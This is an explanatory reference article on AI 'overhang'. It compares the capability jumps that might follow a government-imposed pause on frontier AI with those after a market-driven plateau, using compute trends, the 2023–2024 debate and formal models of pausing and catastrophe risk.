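# Overhang after a market-driven AI plateau and after a government-imposed pause

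## What overhang is and the two kinds of slowdown

In AI policy, an overhang is the extra capability that developers could gain quickly from existing inputs that nobody is using to advance the frontier (the most capable systems of the day). The term comes up most often in an objection to pausing AI by law. According to this objection, if a government stops companies from building stronger systems, chips and ideas will keep accumulating, and developers will use them all at once when the ban ends. AI capability would then stall and jump instead of rising fairly steadily.

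Progress could also stop without any law, because making systems larger no longer improves them much or because investors lose patience. It is less obvious that this kind of stop would also lead to a sudden jump in capability once progress resumed. That depends on what happens to the chips, money and researchers in the meantime.

### The inputs to AI progress

Developers build an AI model through a training run, an enormous calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. This requires chips, electricity, data, algorithms, skilled people and money. Compute, the amount of calculation that the available chips can deliver, has grown especially fast. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more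 chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. They have also made algorithmic progress, which means improving their methods to get the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute.

Progress at the frontier can stop while many of its inputs keep growing. A law against very large training runs does not, by itself, stop engineers from designing next year's chips. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) distinguishes between a technology and its most important input, such as vehicles and their engines. Engine makers can keep improving engines in years when nobody is building faster cars.

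Whether restricting a technology slows progress in its components depends on how much of the market for those components it makes up. Very fast cars make up practically none of the market for jet engines, so banning them would not affect progress in jet engines. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. Heninger therefore expects regulating AI to slow progress in the chips as well.

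That point has some force, but frontier developers are only part of the AI market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to uses such as the recommender systems behind social media feeds. Frontier companies also use part of their compute to serve customers, and a halt to capability research (training stronger models and running the experiments that lead to them) would not have to affect that part. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving chips from capability research to serving customers and safety work, which would keep the chips in use.

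### When a restriction leads to rapid progress later

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) defines overhang by what leading developers could do quickly "if they wanted to and were allowed to", mainly by scaling up training compute. Overhang defined this way can be measured. If the law capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations and a company had the chips for a run of 10²⁸, the overhang would be a factor of 100.

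A large overhang does not guarantee a leap. For a restriction on training compute to cause rapid progress later, Stein-Perlman argues, two conditions must both hold:

1. The restriction ends suddenly, or developers suddenly find a way around it.
2. Progress can largely return to where it would have been without the restriction.

As for the first condition, if a cap on training compute is stable and nobody can evade it, it doesn't matter what developers would do without it. If the government raises the cap gradually, developers also use up the overhang gradually. The worrying case is a cap that suddenly stops working. The law might expire without being renewed, a court might strike it down, or a legislature might repeal it in alarm at a rival country's advance. Companies might also move abroad or hide their training runs. Hiding a run becomes easier as the world's total compute grows and any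 given run becomes a smaller share of it. Stein-Perlman advises deciding what will follow a cap before imposing it.

The second condition is that developers can make up all the technological ground lost during a pause, which is easy to assume without noticing. Heninger describes a thought experiment in which the world bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifts the ban completely. The overhang is then the gap between actual capabilities and what they could be "if the pause had never been enacted, or were completely lifted". Those two cases give the same gap only if the condition holds. Otherwise, capabilities after the ban is lifted would be lower than if there had never been a ban.

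The word has other meanings, which cause a lot of confusion. In the LessWrong forum post *Taboo compute overhang*, Stein-Perlman reports asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. An older definition, in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, concerns running AI systems rather than training them. If enough computers already exist when somebody writes the software for a powerful AI, many copies of it could soon be running.

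*Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) uses the word in a more recent sense, for problems that build up for AI companies because their models improve so fast. Slowing down shrinks this kind of overhang, whereas the fear in the debate about pauses is that slowing down creates one.

### Two simple models of what happens after a stop

Stein-Perlman describes two simple models, at opposite extremes, of how much lost progress developers could recover after a pause. In the catch-up model, what is possible keeps rising even while developers are barred from pursuing it, and they jump to that level once the pause ends. In the other model, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year pause leaves them permanently two years behind.

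Suppose that the best AI system scores 100 on a capability index, that the frontier normally gains 10 points a year, and that progress stops completely for two years. Suppose also that developers take one year to do whatever catching up they can.

| | Score when the stop begins | Score two years later, when it ends | Score one year after that | Gain in that last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | 100 | 120 | 130 | 10 |
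| Full catch-up | 100 | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| Half the lost ground recovered | 100 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Resume at the old rate | 100 | 100 | 110 | 10 |

Even with full catch-up, the score never exceeds what it would have been without the stop. The problem is that it rises 30 points in one year, so safety researchers and regulators would face three years' worth of new capabilities in that year, after two years in which they could study only the old ones. Those two years still have some value, though how much is a separate dispute. If developers resume at the old rate, there is no burst, and the stop has simply delayed progress by two years.

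Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies between the two models but doesn't claim to know where. If someone in 2018 had been given enough chips to train a model the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the result might have been only a little worse than GPT-4. That would mean progress depends almost entirely on compute, and a developer that leaves a pause with far more chips could make a large, sudden advance. But if the 2018 model would have been poor despite its enormous expense, then the years of work in between mattered, and chips alone cannot replace them.

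There are good reasons to doubt that developers would fully catch up after a stop. They learn by doing, and a very large training run goes better if the same team did one a tenth of the size the year before. Some improvements in method become available or worthwhile only at larger scales, so researchers limited to small runs would not find all of them. Progress also feeds on itself, because better models bring in revenue and investment, attract talented people, and speed up research directly. A stop interrupts these loops, and the curve developers would otherwise have followed depends partly on the progress that the stop prevents.

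The last of those loops has become much stronger since Stein-Perlman wrote. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main reason for a sharp acceleration since the summer of 2026. Amodei has a close view of this as chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers. The stronger loop has two opposing effects on overhang. Developers would miss out on the better AI research assistants they would have built without a halt, which makes a complete return to the old curve harder. But the existing assistants would still be there when the halt ended, and developers with a larger stock of chips could run more of them.

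### A government-imposed pause and a market-driven plateau

A government-imposed pause is a halt or cap on frontier AI development that a law or treaty requires, while further progress remains technically possible. Milder proposals would slow progress without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pausing, which means halting progress and later resuming it, from pacing, which means choosing how fast development goes. A legal limit on the speed of development could still leave some capability unused, though less than a complete halt of the same length.

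A market-driven plateau is a slowdown caused by diminishing returns or lost investor confidence. Developers are legally free to go further, but doing so is too expensive or they cannot find anyone to fund it. Official forecasters take this possibility seriously. Two of the four scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) are titled "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows".

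The two AI Impacts posts mostly leave this case aside. Heninger looks for pauses with an outside cause, such as a regulation or a war, arguing that a technology that runs into its own technical limits is a poor guide to AI policy. Heninger acknowledges that AI could stall for technical reasons and then grow rapidly under a new approach, but treats this as a different concern. Stein-Perlman notes that a sudden rise in funding could let developers scale up quickly, but sets this aside because it is unrelated to restrictions. These omissions are reasonable in posts about regulation, but new approaches and renewed funding are the main ways a plateau might end with a jump.

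A plateau can be harmful even if investment falls along with progress. Installed compute, meaning all the AI chips in working order at a given time, is a stock, and the new chips that companies buy each year are a flow. A loss of confidence cuts the flow, but the chips that companies bought in better years remain.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick. That stock had tripled over the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added in 2025. If purchases fell by half in 2026, a severe slump for the chip industry, the stock would still grow by a third, to nearly 27 million. The stock stops growing only when purchases fall close to zero, and it shrinks only as chips fail or their owners retire them.

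Flat spending would hardly slow the growth of the chip stock at first, because chips keep improving in performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a budget that bought 13 million H100-equivalents in one year would buy about 20 million in the next, which would double the stock. A slump deep enough to hold back chip design would weaken this effect.

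Construction adds a further delay. The largest projects have a long lead time, which is the interval between deciding to expand compute and having it running. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar figure for a major upgrade to a chip factory. Unless companies cancel their orders, compute they commissioned in a boom will keep arriving well into the slump.

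Investment can fall without the amount of compute falling, but that doesn't prove that a plateau creates a large overhang. Chips that are serving customers are available for training only if their owners divert them, and if the plateau came from diminishing returns, adding more chips to the same methods would achieve little.

### Why the question is live

As of December 2026, no plateau is under way. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Among models without that training, the best score has risen by 6 points a year. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter is also still growing quickly, doubling about every nine months, though Epoch AI's *AI chips* notes that this is slower than in the surge of 2023.

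AI developers have begun asking for ways to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Most of what they support falls well short of a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits, but calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable.

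Legislators considering such measures will hear that any slowdown only causes problems later. They may also hear that they don't need to act because the boom will run out of money or ideas by itself. To judge either claim, they need to know which inputs keep growing during each kind of slowdown and how abruptly each kind is likely to end.

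## The argument that the two slowdowns differ, and the objections to it

Someone who fears an overhang after a legal pause, but not after a market-driven plateau, has to accept four premises:

1. While a law halts capability research, the inputs to AI progress keep growing.
2. In a market plateau, the inputs fall along with progress.
3. Developers can quickly turn unused inputs into capability.
4. A legal halt ends suddenly, whereas a market plateau ends gradually.

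If developers need years to turn unused inputs into capability, neither slowdown ends in a jump. The contrast between the two slowdowns depends on the other premises. More accumulated inputs make a bigger jump possible, and a more sudden ending leaves less time to prepare for it. A critic of pauses could concede one of these points and still have part of the argument.

The table shows where each input would probably go. It assumes a law that stops capability research but lets companies serve customers, and a plateau that begins with diminishing returns and then discourages investors.

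| Input | Legal halt | Market plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Grow | Grow at first from earlier orders, then level off |
| New chip production | Grows more slowly, or falls if other uses don't replace training | Falls, unless existing models keep selling well |
| Chip design | Continues, perhaps with less funding | Continues, but slows in a deep slump |
| Algorithms | Improve if the law allows smaller experiments | Improve more slowly if budgets shrink, though researchers have more reason to seek new methods |
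| People | Leave if they expect a long halt | Leave if companies cut research |
| Money | Speculative investment falls, revenue from existing models continues | Investment falls, revenue may or may not |
| Experience of large training runs | Stops growing and fades | Continues up to the largest size that still pays |

The last row goes against the argument. A law can stop everyone from doing the largest runs, whereas during a plateau companies may repeat them as often as they can afford to. The differences in most of the other rows depend on how strict the law is or whether customers keep paying.

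### The debate in 2023 and 2024

Overhang was one of the main objections to pausing in a 2023 debate that Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted among people who all considered AI dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023). He gives two reasons why a simple six-month pause might leave the world worse off. The first is that less careful rivals would catch up. The second is overhang, because a pause would slow work on algorithms only slightly and "wouldn't slow hardware progress at all", so companies would then rush to use six months of better hardware in one jump.

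That claim is nearly right about hardware over six months, because companies have already ordered most of the chips that will arrive. But the jump would be modest, since frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, or a little over twofold in six months. Alexander adds that most people expected companies to spend more than six months preparing their next big model anyway, in which case the pause would change very little.

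Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate, considered longer pauses. Proposals usually restricted training but not chips, which have many other uses. If performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as Belrose assumed, better hardware alone would make AI systems run 16 times faster after a decade. At the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, they would run about 54 times faster. Alexander reports that Belrose also expected a pause to end messily, with countries outside it starting to catch up and political pressure making it hard to lift the restrictions gradually.

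The main reply, *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024), separates the claim that overhang makes a pause less useful than it looks from the much stronger claim that overhang makes a pause worse than no pause. To defend the stronger claim, a critic must show that safety researchers learn most from models close to superhuman ability, and that capability rebounds so fast after a pause that researchers get less time with such models than they would have had otherwise.

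Suppose the final stretch to superhuman AI would take two years without a pause. Researchers would lose time only if developers used up the overhang much faster than that after a pause, say in a few months. According to the essay, the rebound would probably be slow because a pause would reduce demand for nearly every input. Companies would spend less on chip design, chip factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work also has to happen in sequence, so working through much of the overhang might take nearly as long after a pause as without one.

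Commenters on the essay disagreed. One estimated the effect of a three-year pause. Three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last, would let a given budget buy 64 times as much compute. Better algorithms would contribute at least another factor of 64, bringing the total to at least 4,096. If the amount the largest companies were willing to spend doubled each year, that would multiply the total by eight. By this estimate, the first big training run after the pause would be equivalent to one about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it.

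These numbers are on the high side. At 49% a year, three years of chip progress gives a factor of 3.3, compared with the commenter's 64. For algorithmic progress, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which gives a factor of 23 over three years. With the commenter's assumption about spending, the combined factor is about 600.

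Even a factor of 600 may be too high. To reach it, companies would have to keep raising budgets they weren't allowed to use, and algorithms would have to improve at the old rate. Carlsmith expects slower improvement if a pause substantially reduces capabilities work and the compute available for experiments. Three years without a pause would have given a factor of nearly 3,000, from fivefold annual growth in training compute and the same algorithmic progress. Developers would therefore come out of the pause well below the old trend, but a 600-fold increase would still be a lot to absorb at once.

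Another commenter thought the answer depended on the kind of pause. If governments stopped AI research altogether, only hardware would keep improving, and the essay's reasoning would hold. But the commenter considered a cap on the largest training runs much more realistic. Under a cap, researchers could keep improving algorithms on smaller models, and customers would keep paying for existing ones. Newcomers would also have a reason to invest, since they could catch up with the leading companies while the cap held those companies back. The commenter concluded that a cap would leave "90% of the problem with overhang".

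This is a good objection to the essay's list of falling inputs, because the list fits a broad halt much better than a narrow cap. It is weaker evidence that the rebound would be fast.

More recent writers treat overhang as one worry among many. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that hardware and algorithms advance during the pause and cause explosive progress when it ends. Another is that the pause becomes a permanent ban. The same pause cannot do both, because the first harm occurs only if the pause ends, so a critic who fears both should not count each at full weight.

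### Whether inputs keep growing during a legal halt

Heninger, who found hardly any cases of overhang in the history of other technologies, offers three possible explanations and describes them as speculative.

- **Governments seldom lift bans completely.** The coalition that won a ban usually still exists when the ban is due to end, and it now has the status quo on its side. The industry has lost money and influence in the meantime.
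- **Bans drive away capital and talent.** New technologies depend on hype, and even a temporary ban tells investors that this one may not be the next big thing. Investors can return quickly. People take longer, because students have chosen other careers and experienced staff have moved to other fields.
- **Bans reduce demand for the input.** If AI companies buy fewer chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them.

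Only the last two explanations give reasons to doubt that inputs keep growing. The first concerns how a halt ends. The point about hype is also weaker for AI than for the technologies Heninger had in mind, which often don't make money yet. A company with paying customers still needs chips to serve them after a ban on training. One commenter on the 2024 essay doubted that a pause would put many people off the field unless it had lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue.

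The five best-equipped developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. As a rough estimate, if they devote half of theirs to capability research, a halt would free less than a quarter of the world total, not counting smaller developers' chips. The world's stock tripled in 2025. If other uses kept growing at that pace, they would absorb the freed chips in about three months. Their growth would probably be slower, because some of it comes from people wanting to use new models. At a quarter of the pace, absorbing the chips would take about a year.

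The assumption that developers devote half of their compute to capability research comes from two models by the economist Li Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In both models, compute doubles every six months whatever developers do with it. That assumption is reasonable for a pause of about a year, during which chipmakers would mostly be filling existing orders, but doubtful for a pause of ten years.

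Legislators can also make the premise false on purpose by restricting chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a ban on building new data centres and chip factories, under which capability would rise slowly through better software. This would leave a much smaller overhang if the arrangement failed. But secret projects can get hold of software more easily than hardware, and Forethought thinks that raising capability through more compute is probably safer than doing so through new algorithms. It leans towards restricting hardware first, partly because governments can allow more chips later but would struggle to destroy chips that people already depend on.

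If a pause became law, orders for projects that take years to build would be early evidence about this premise. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build. If companies cancelled many such projects, that would support Heninger. If they kept commissioning them, they would be betting either that the pause would end or that existing models would sell for years.

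### Whether inputs fall together in a market plateau

The case for this premise starts with how investors decide what to fund. Epoch AI expects them to expand compute in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see what each step earns before paying for the next. They are reluctant to skip steps. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If one step produces a disappointing model, investors have a good reason not to fund the next. A legal halt gives them no such evidence, because nobody finds out how good the next model would have been.

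That reasoning applies to investment in better models, but not to investment in running existing ones. Suppose that larger training runs stop being worth the money but businesses keep finding new uses for current systems. Developers move chips from training to serving customers, earn a profit, and build more data centres to meet demand. The stock of chips then keeps growing for the same reason it would during a legal halt.

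Such demand could last a long time. Tom Reed's summary of an interview describes a large "product overhang" (another use of the word), meaning that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if companies trained no new ones. The interviewee was explaining why a pause need not halt economic growth, but the point applies equally to a plateau.

Share prices may be a poor guide to whether this is happening. Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (June 2026) reported that chip stocks were falling from record highs and some compute was getting cheaper to rent, while demand for AI was still growing. The slump shows how investors can lose enthusiasm while usage increases, though a brief fall in share prices isn't a plateau in AI progress.

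Research might also stay strong in a plateau. When bigger runs disappoint, researchers have more reason to look for other methods, and no law prevents them from testing a promising one at full scale. But companies may cut research budgets to protect their profits, and it's hard to know which effect would be larger.

The premise fits a harsher kind of plateau, in which customers decide that existing models aren't worth the price. Revenue, chip orders and hiring would then fall together. Figures on paid use and on chip purchases for serving customers, from a period when capability gains had slowed, would help tell the two kinds of plateau apart. Falling chip rental prices alone would not be enough, since they could result from either weak demand or a large supply of new chips.

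This premise has the weakest support of the four. A plateau could go this way, but there is no obvious reason to treat that as the default while existing models earn money.

### How fast unused inputs become capability

A stock of unused chips produces a jump only if developers can use the chips well at short notice. Stein-Perlman's post for AI Impacts gives two reasons to doubt that they can. The first is that teams need practice, since they learn from each training run how to do a larger one. The second is that better models bring in money and talent and speed up research, which helps developers build still better models. Capable models can also generate useful data, or help people generate it, as when a chatbot's users reveal what they want from it.

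One loop slows progress instead, because a frightening new capability may lead companies or governments to hold back. Stein-Perlman thinks the loops speed up progress on balance, which makes developers less likely to catch up fully after a stop.

Some feedback loops would continue during a halt to training. Companies that could still offer their existing models would keep their revenue and keep learning from their users. They would miss out on better research tools and the experience of progressively larger training runs.

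Suppose a company has enough chips for a run of 10²⁸ operations when a cap of 10²⁶ ends. It can attempt the full run immediately, with a team whose largest previous run was a hundred times smaller, or it can do a run of 10²⁷ first and learn from the mistakes. If each run takes several months, the cautious route spreads the jump over perhaps a year. A company that fears its competitors may not choose it.

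In a plateau, companies lose less of this experience, but they lack a method that makes more compute worthwhile. Until somebody finds one, unused chips can add little to capability. Once somebody does, those chips might add a lot quickly.

The best recent case for rapid conversion comes from Forethought's analysis of Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project has proposed. Under Plan A, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could apply all the banned techniques almost at once, and would have far more chips to run them on. Forethought estimates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, AI systems could improve their successors 25 times faster. But some of the banned techniques might disappoint, since methods that work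 in small experiments don't always work at scale.

Companies that acquire chips faster than they gain experience offer some evidence about this premise. According to Epoch AI, xAI built its Colossus data centre, which has more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days and trained its Grok 3 model there. The closer a newcomer's first very large model comes to matching established companies' models trained with similar compute, the less practice seems to matter. The comparison is imperfect because a newcomer can hire people who have just done large runs elsewhere, and nobody would have such recent experience after a worldwide halt of several years.

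### How each slowdown ends

A pause with an expiry date has the most predictable sudden ending. Companies know in advance when they will be able to use new chips, so they have reason to keep buying them and can have training runs ready to start. Inputs are therefore most likely to keep growing until a sudden end when a pause is short and has a fixed end date. If the pause has no end date, investors have less reason to pay for chips that may never be used for training.

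A legislature can avoid an abrupt end to a pause by setting rules that apply at each new level of capability, with regulators approving the next step once developers have met the safety standard for it. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race suddenly resumes. Unused inputs could still build up under such rules, but developers would be allowed to use only some of them at a time. Heninger's point about bans outliving their original purpose also suggests that a complete overnight repeal is less likely.

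A treaty can collapse without anyone planning it. According to Alexander's summary, Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, thinks an indefinite pause would either break down and release its overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure to stay in force.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how growing compute could itself cause the breakdown. In its main example, two countries pause with one of them six months behind. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work on the first day, but less than six if it resumed after two years of growth in compute. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of them. This date depends on assumed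 numbers, and halving the cost of monitoring moves it to almost 32 months.

Better algorithms would add to the strain. At the rate of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, a country with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years. A collapse of the pause would probably be the worst of these endings, because each country would restart fearing the others and without agreed limits.

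A technical breakthrough could end a market plateau just as abruptly. If researchers found a method that made large training runs worthwhile again, companies could move chips from serving customers to training without anyone's permission. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, show that a new method can matter this much. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast with them as without them.

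The size of the jump would depend on whether companies had kept building during the plateau. If they had stopped, they could use their existing chips at once but would have to wait for more. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and building a very large power plant takes two to three years. Investors who had already lost money might also insist on smaller steps. The breakthrough would then bring a quick gain followed by a slower climb, much as the fourth premise suggests. If companies had kept building throughout, the initial gain would be larger, and the end of the plateau would look a lot like the end of a legal pause.

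The text of the law imposing a halt would show whether the restrictions were due to end all at once, and the history of similar restrictions would show whether governments tend to follow such plans. For a plateau, it would be useful to measure how long competitors take to adopt a new method after its first demonstration.

### The best cases for each side

The argument is strongest when the comparison is between a short cap on the largest training runs and a collapse in demand for AI. If Congress capped training runs for three years, with a fixed end date, companies would keep selling their existing models, order chips for the day the cap expires, and improve their algorithms in smaller experiments. If demand collapsed instead, companies would cancel their chip orders and research teams would break up, so a recovery would have to wait for new data centres. In these two cases, we should expect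 a sharper jump after the cap.

Other cases support the opposite conclusion. A treaty could have no end date, restrict chip production as well as training, and let developers proceed only in approved steps. Plan A partly fits this description. In their summary of an interview about it, Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox report that it would cap economic growth through tradable permits for compute and would allow the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers had not learned to control advanced AI. But Forethought calculates that the world's compute would still increase about a hundredfold by 2033, so there would be a large overhang if Plan A failed.

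A plateau with profitable products would set no limit on chips, and companies could apply a breakthrough on the day they found it. Governments might also be less prepared than at the end of a pause. To enforce a pause, governments need inspectors and a record of who owns large numbers of chips. A government that had relied on the market to slow AI might have neither.

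## Formal models of a stop while compute keeps growing

Li Gan's two papers show how much depends on whether compute keeps growing during a stop. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is about a single AI laboratory under regulation, and *Agreements Have a Clock* is about two countries that agree to pause. Both use the same small model of AI progress, which gives a formula for how fast a laboratory would move after waiting. The formula also helps in thinking about a market-driven plateau.

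### How compute becomes progress

Gan follows one laboratory between two milestones. At the first, AI can fully automate software engineering. At the second, it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, written F, equals 0 when the laboratory reaches the first milestone and 1 when it reaches the second. Compute grows at a constant rate G from its starting level K₀:

K(t) = K₀ · e^(Gt)

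Time t is in months, and Gan chooses G so that compute doubles every six months. The laboratory puts a share x of its compute into capability research and uses the rest for customers and safety research. Capability then rises at this speed:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here xK is the compute used for capability research, and the exponent ε sets how strongly research speed responds to extra compute. Gan uses ε = 1/2, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its research speed. φ(F) is how productive research is at capability F, and it rises as AI gets better at AI research. In Gan's example, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the second milestone as at the first.

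At full speed, with half its compute in capability research, the laboratory gets from one milestone to the other in 18 months. Because compute and φ are both rising, progress is 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning, and the laboratory covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

The 18 months is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the values of G, ε and φ for illustration, so none of these numbers is a measurement. The AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The model is more useful for showing how the quantities depend on one another than for predicting dates.

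### Why a laboratory that waits moves faster afterwards

If the laboratory stops capability research at the first milestone and later restarts it with the same share of its compute, the two equations determine its speed after the restart.

1. Research productivity φ depends only on capability. Getting from F = 0 to F = 1 therefore takes a fixed amount of research, whenever the laboratory does it.
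2. Call (xK)^ε the laboratory's research capacity. With ε = 1/2, it doubles every 12 months when compute doubles every six. In 18 months at full speed, the laboratory does as much research as it would in 31.7 months at its starting capacity.
3. During the stop, compute grows while capability stands still. If research capacity has risen to m times its old level by the restart, every month of work achieves m times as much as it would have at first.
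4. If compute then resumes its normal growth, the time T needed to cover the same ground is T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/m) months.

With m = 1, the formula gives the original 18 months. The table below applies it to a 24-month stop. The figures are this reference's own calculations from Gan's equations, and they assume that compute resumes doubling every six months at the restart.

| Compute during the 24-month stop | Compute at the restart, relative to the start | Research capacity (m) | Months to cover the ground that takes 18 at full speed | Delay in reaching the second milestone |
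|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 16 | 4 | 6.5 | 12.5 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 4 | 2 | 11.2 | 17.2 months |
| Stays flat | 1 | 1 | 18.0 | 24 months |
| Shrinks by 30 percent | 0.7 | 0.84 | 20.1 | 26.1 months |

If compute keeps doubling every six months, the laboratory makes up nearly half of the two years it lost. This puts Gan's model between the two extremes described earlier, in which developers catch up completely or not at all. If compute stays flat, the laboratory makes up none of the lost time.

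The actual stock of AI chips has grown a little more slowly than in Gan's example. It tripled in 2025, and two years at that pace would multiply compute by nine and produce a stretch of about 8.2 months.

The burst is strongest at the beginning. After a two-year stop in which compute doubles every six months, the laboratory starts out four times as fast as it would have been at the same capability without the stop. By the second milestone it is only about twice as fast, because a laboratory that never stopped would also have gained a lot of compute by then. The upper half of the capability range takes about six weeks instead of three months, which still leaves very little time to test the systems.

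The result depends a good deal on ε. If research speed rose in full proportion to compute (ε = 1), the laboratory would need 3.1 months after the same stop. With ε = 1/4, it would need 10.2 months. Someone who thinks AI research is mostly limited by experiments should therefore expect a sharper jump than someone who thinks it is mostly limited by ideas, even if they agree on the future number of chips.

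Gan points out that a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original path exactly by putting an eighth of its compute into capability research instead of half. If it started two years late, it would need about 3 percent. A law that limited this share after a pause could prevent the burst altogether and leave the rest of the compute for other work.

Gan builds a policy on this idea. The laboratory spends a year putting all its compute into safety research, then develops AI at the original pace and puts its spare compute into safety research. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent, or to 8 percent if safety research is about two-thirds as productive as Gan assumes. However, customers get no service until the second milestone, 30 months after the start. A company in a race would also have a strong incentive to use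 its spare chips for capability research, so regulators would have to keep enforcing the limit after the pause officially ended.

### What the model assumes about compute

The results in the table differ only because of how compute changed during the stop, which is the point people disagree about. Gan's model cannot settle this because it treats G as a fixed input, regardless of what the laboratory is allowed to do. Gan lists this as a limitation and notes that slowing AI development could change how much companies invest. For example, a laboratory allowed to use only a small share of its compute for research might buy more chips to regain speed.

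*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, treats compute as a stock that grows when companies invest and shrinks at a constant rate as chips fail or become obsolete, so the stock falls if investment stops. Doubling the speed of expansion more than doubles its cost, because suppliers run into bottlenecks. If a company let its stock run down in a slump, rebuilding quickly would be expensive, which would soften any burst when the slump ended.

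The table also favors the cases with flat or shrinking compute, because it assumes that normal growth resumes immediately. If compute stayed flat for two years and then doubled only every 12 months, the laboratory would need 22.5 months to make the same progress. If compute never grew again, it would need 31.7 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also models progress as dependent on continued compute growth, so halving that growth halves the rate of progress.

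A plateau caused by diminishing returns also differs from a legal pause in that φ has fallen and must recover before extra chips can produce a jump. A legal pause leaves φ unchanged but bars the laboratory from using it.

The recovery of φ matters as much as the number of chips, because doubling φ has the same effect on speed as quadrupling compute. If compute grew sixteenfold but a new method restores φ to only half its old level, the laboratory needs 11.2 months for the stretch, instead of 6.5 with a full recovery. With flat compute and the same half-recovery, it needs 26.6 months.

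But if a new method made research twice as productive as before the plateau, a laboratory with flat compute would make the same progress in 11.2 months, the same time as after a two-year legal pause in which compute quadrupled. A plateau can therefore end in a jump even if investment collapsed, provided that the breakthrough is large enough and the old chips still work.

The model omits two things that would have opposite effects on the burst. Gan treats better algorithms as part of the capability that research produces, so they cannot accumulate during a stop. A cap that let researchers keep improving algorithms on small models would therefore lead to a bigger burst than the formula gives. The model also assumes a laboratory can use sixteen times the compute on its first day back, but real teams would first need practice at larger training runs. That delay could matter a great deal over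 a period as short as 6.5 months.

### Danger per month and danger per step

A burst of progress is worrying mainly because it might make a catastrophe more likely. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and distinguishes two sources of danger.

- **Danger per month** comes from having an AI system of a given capability in the world. The longer the system is in use, the more chances it has to do something disastrous.
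- **Danger per step** comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes.

A pause affects the danger per step and the danger per month differently. While the laboratory waits, it takes no steps, but the danger per month continues. After the restart, it takes all the steps it would have taken without the pause. If it takes them faster, it spends fewer months at each level of capability.

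Gan sums danger into a cumulative hazard H, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed this probability is 75 percent, which corresponds to H = 1.386. The 75 percent is another judgment from the AI Futures Project's example. Each of the two sources contributes half of the hazard, and three quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability range.

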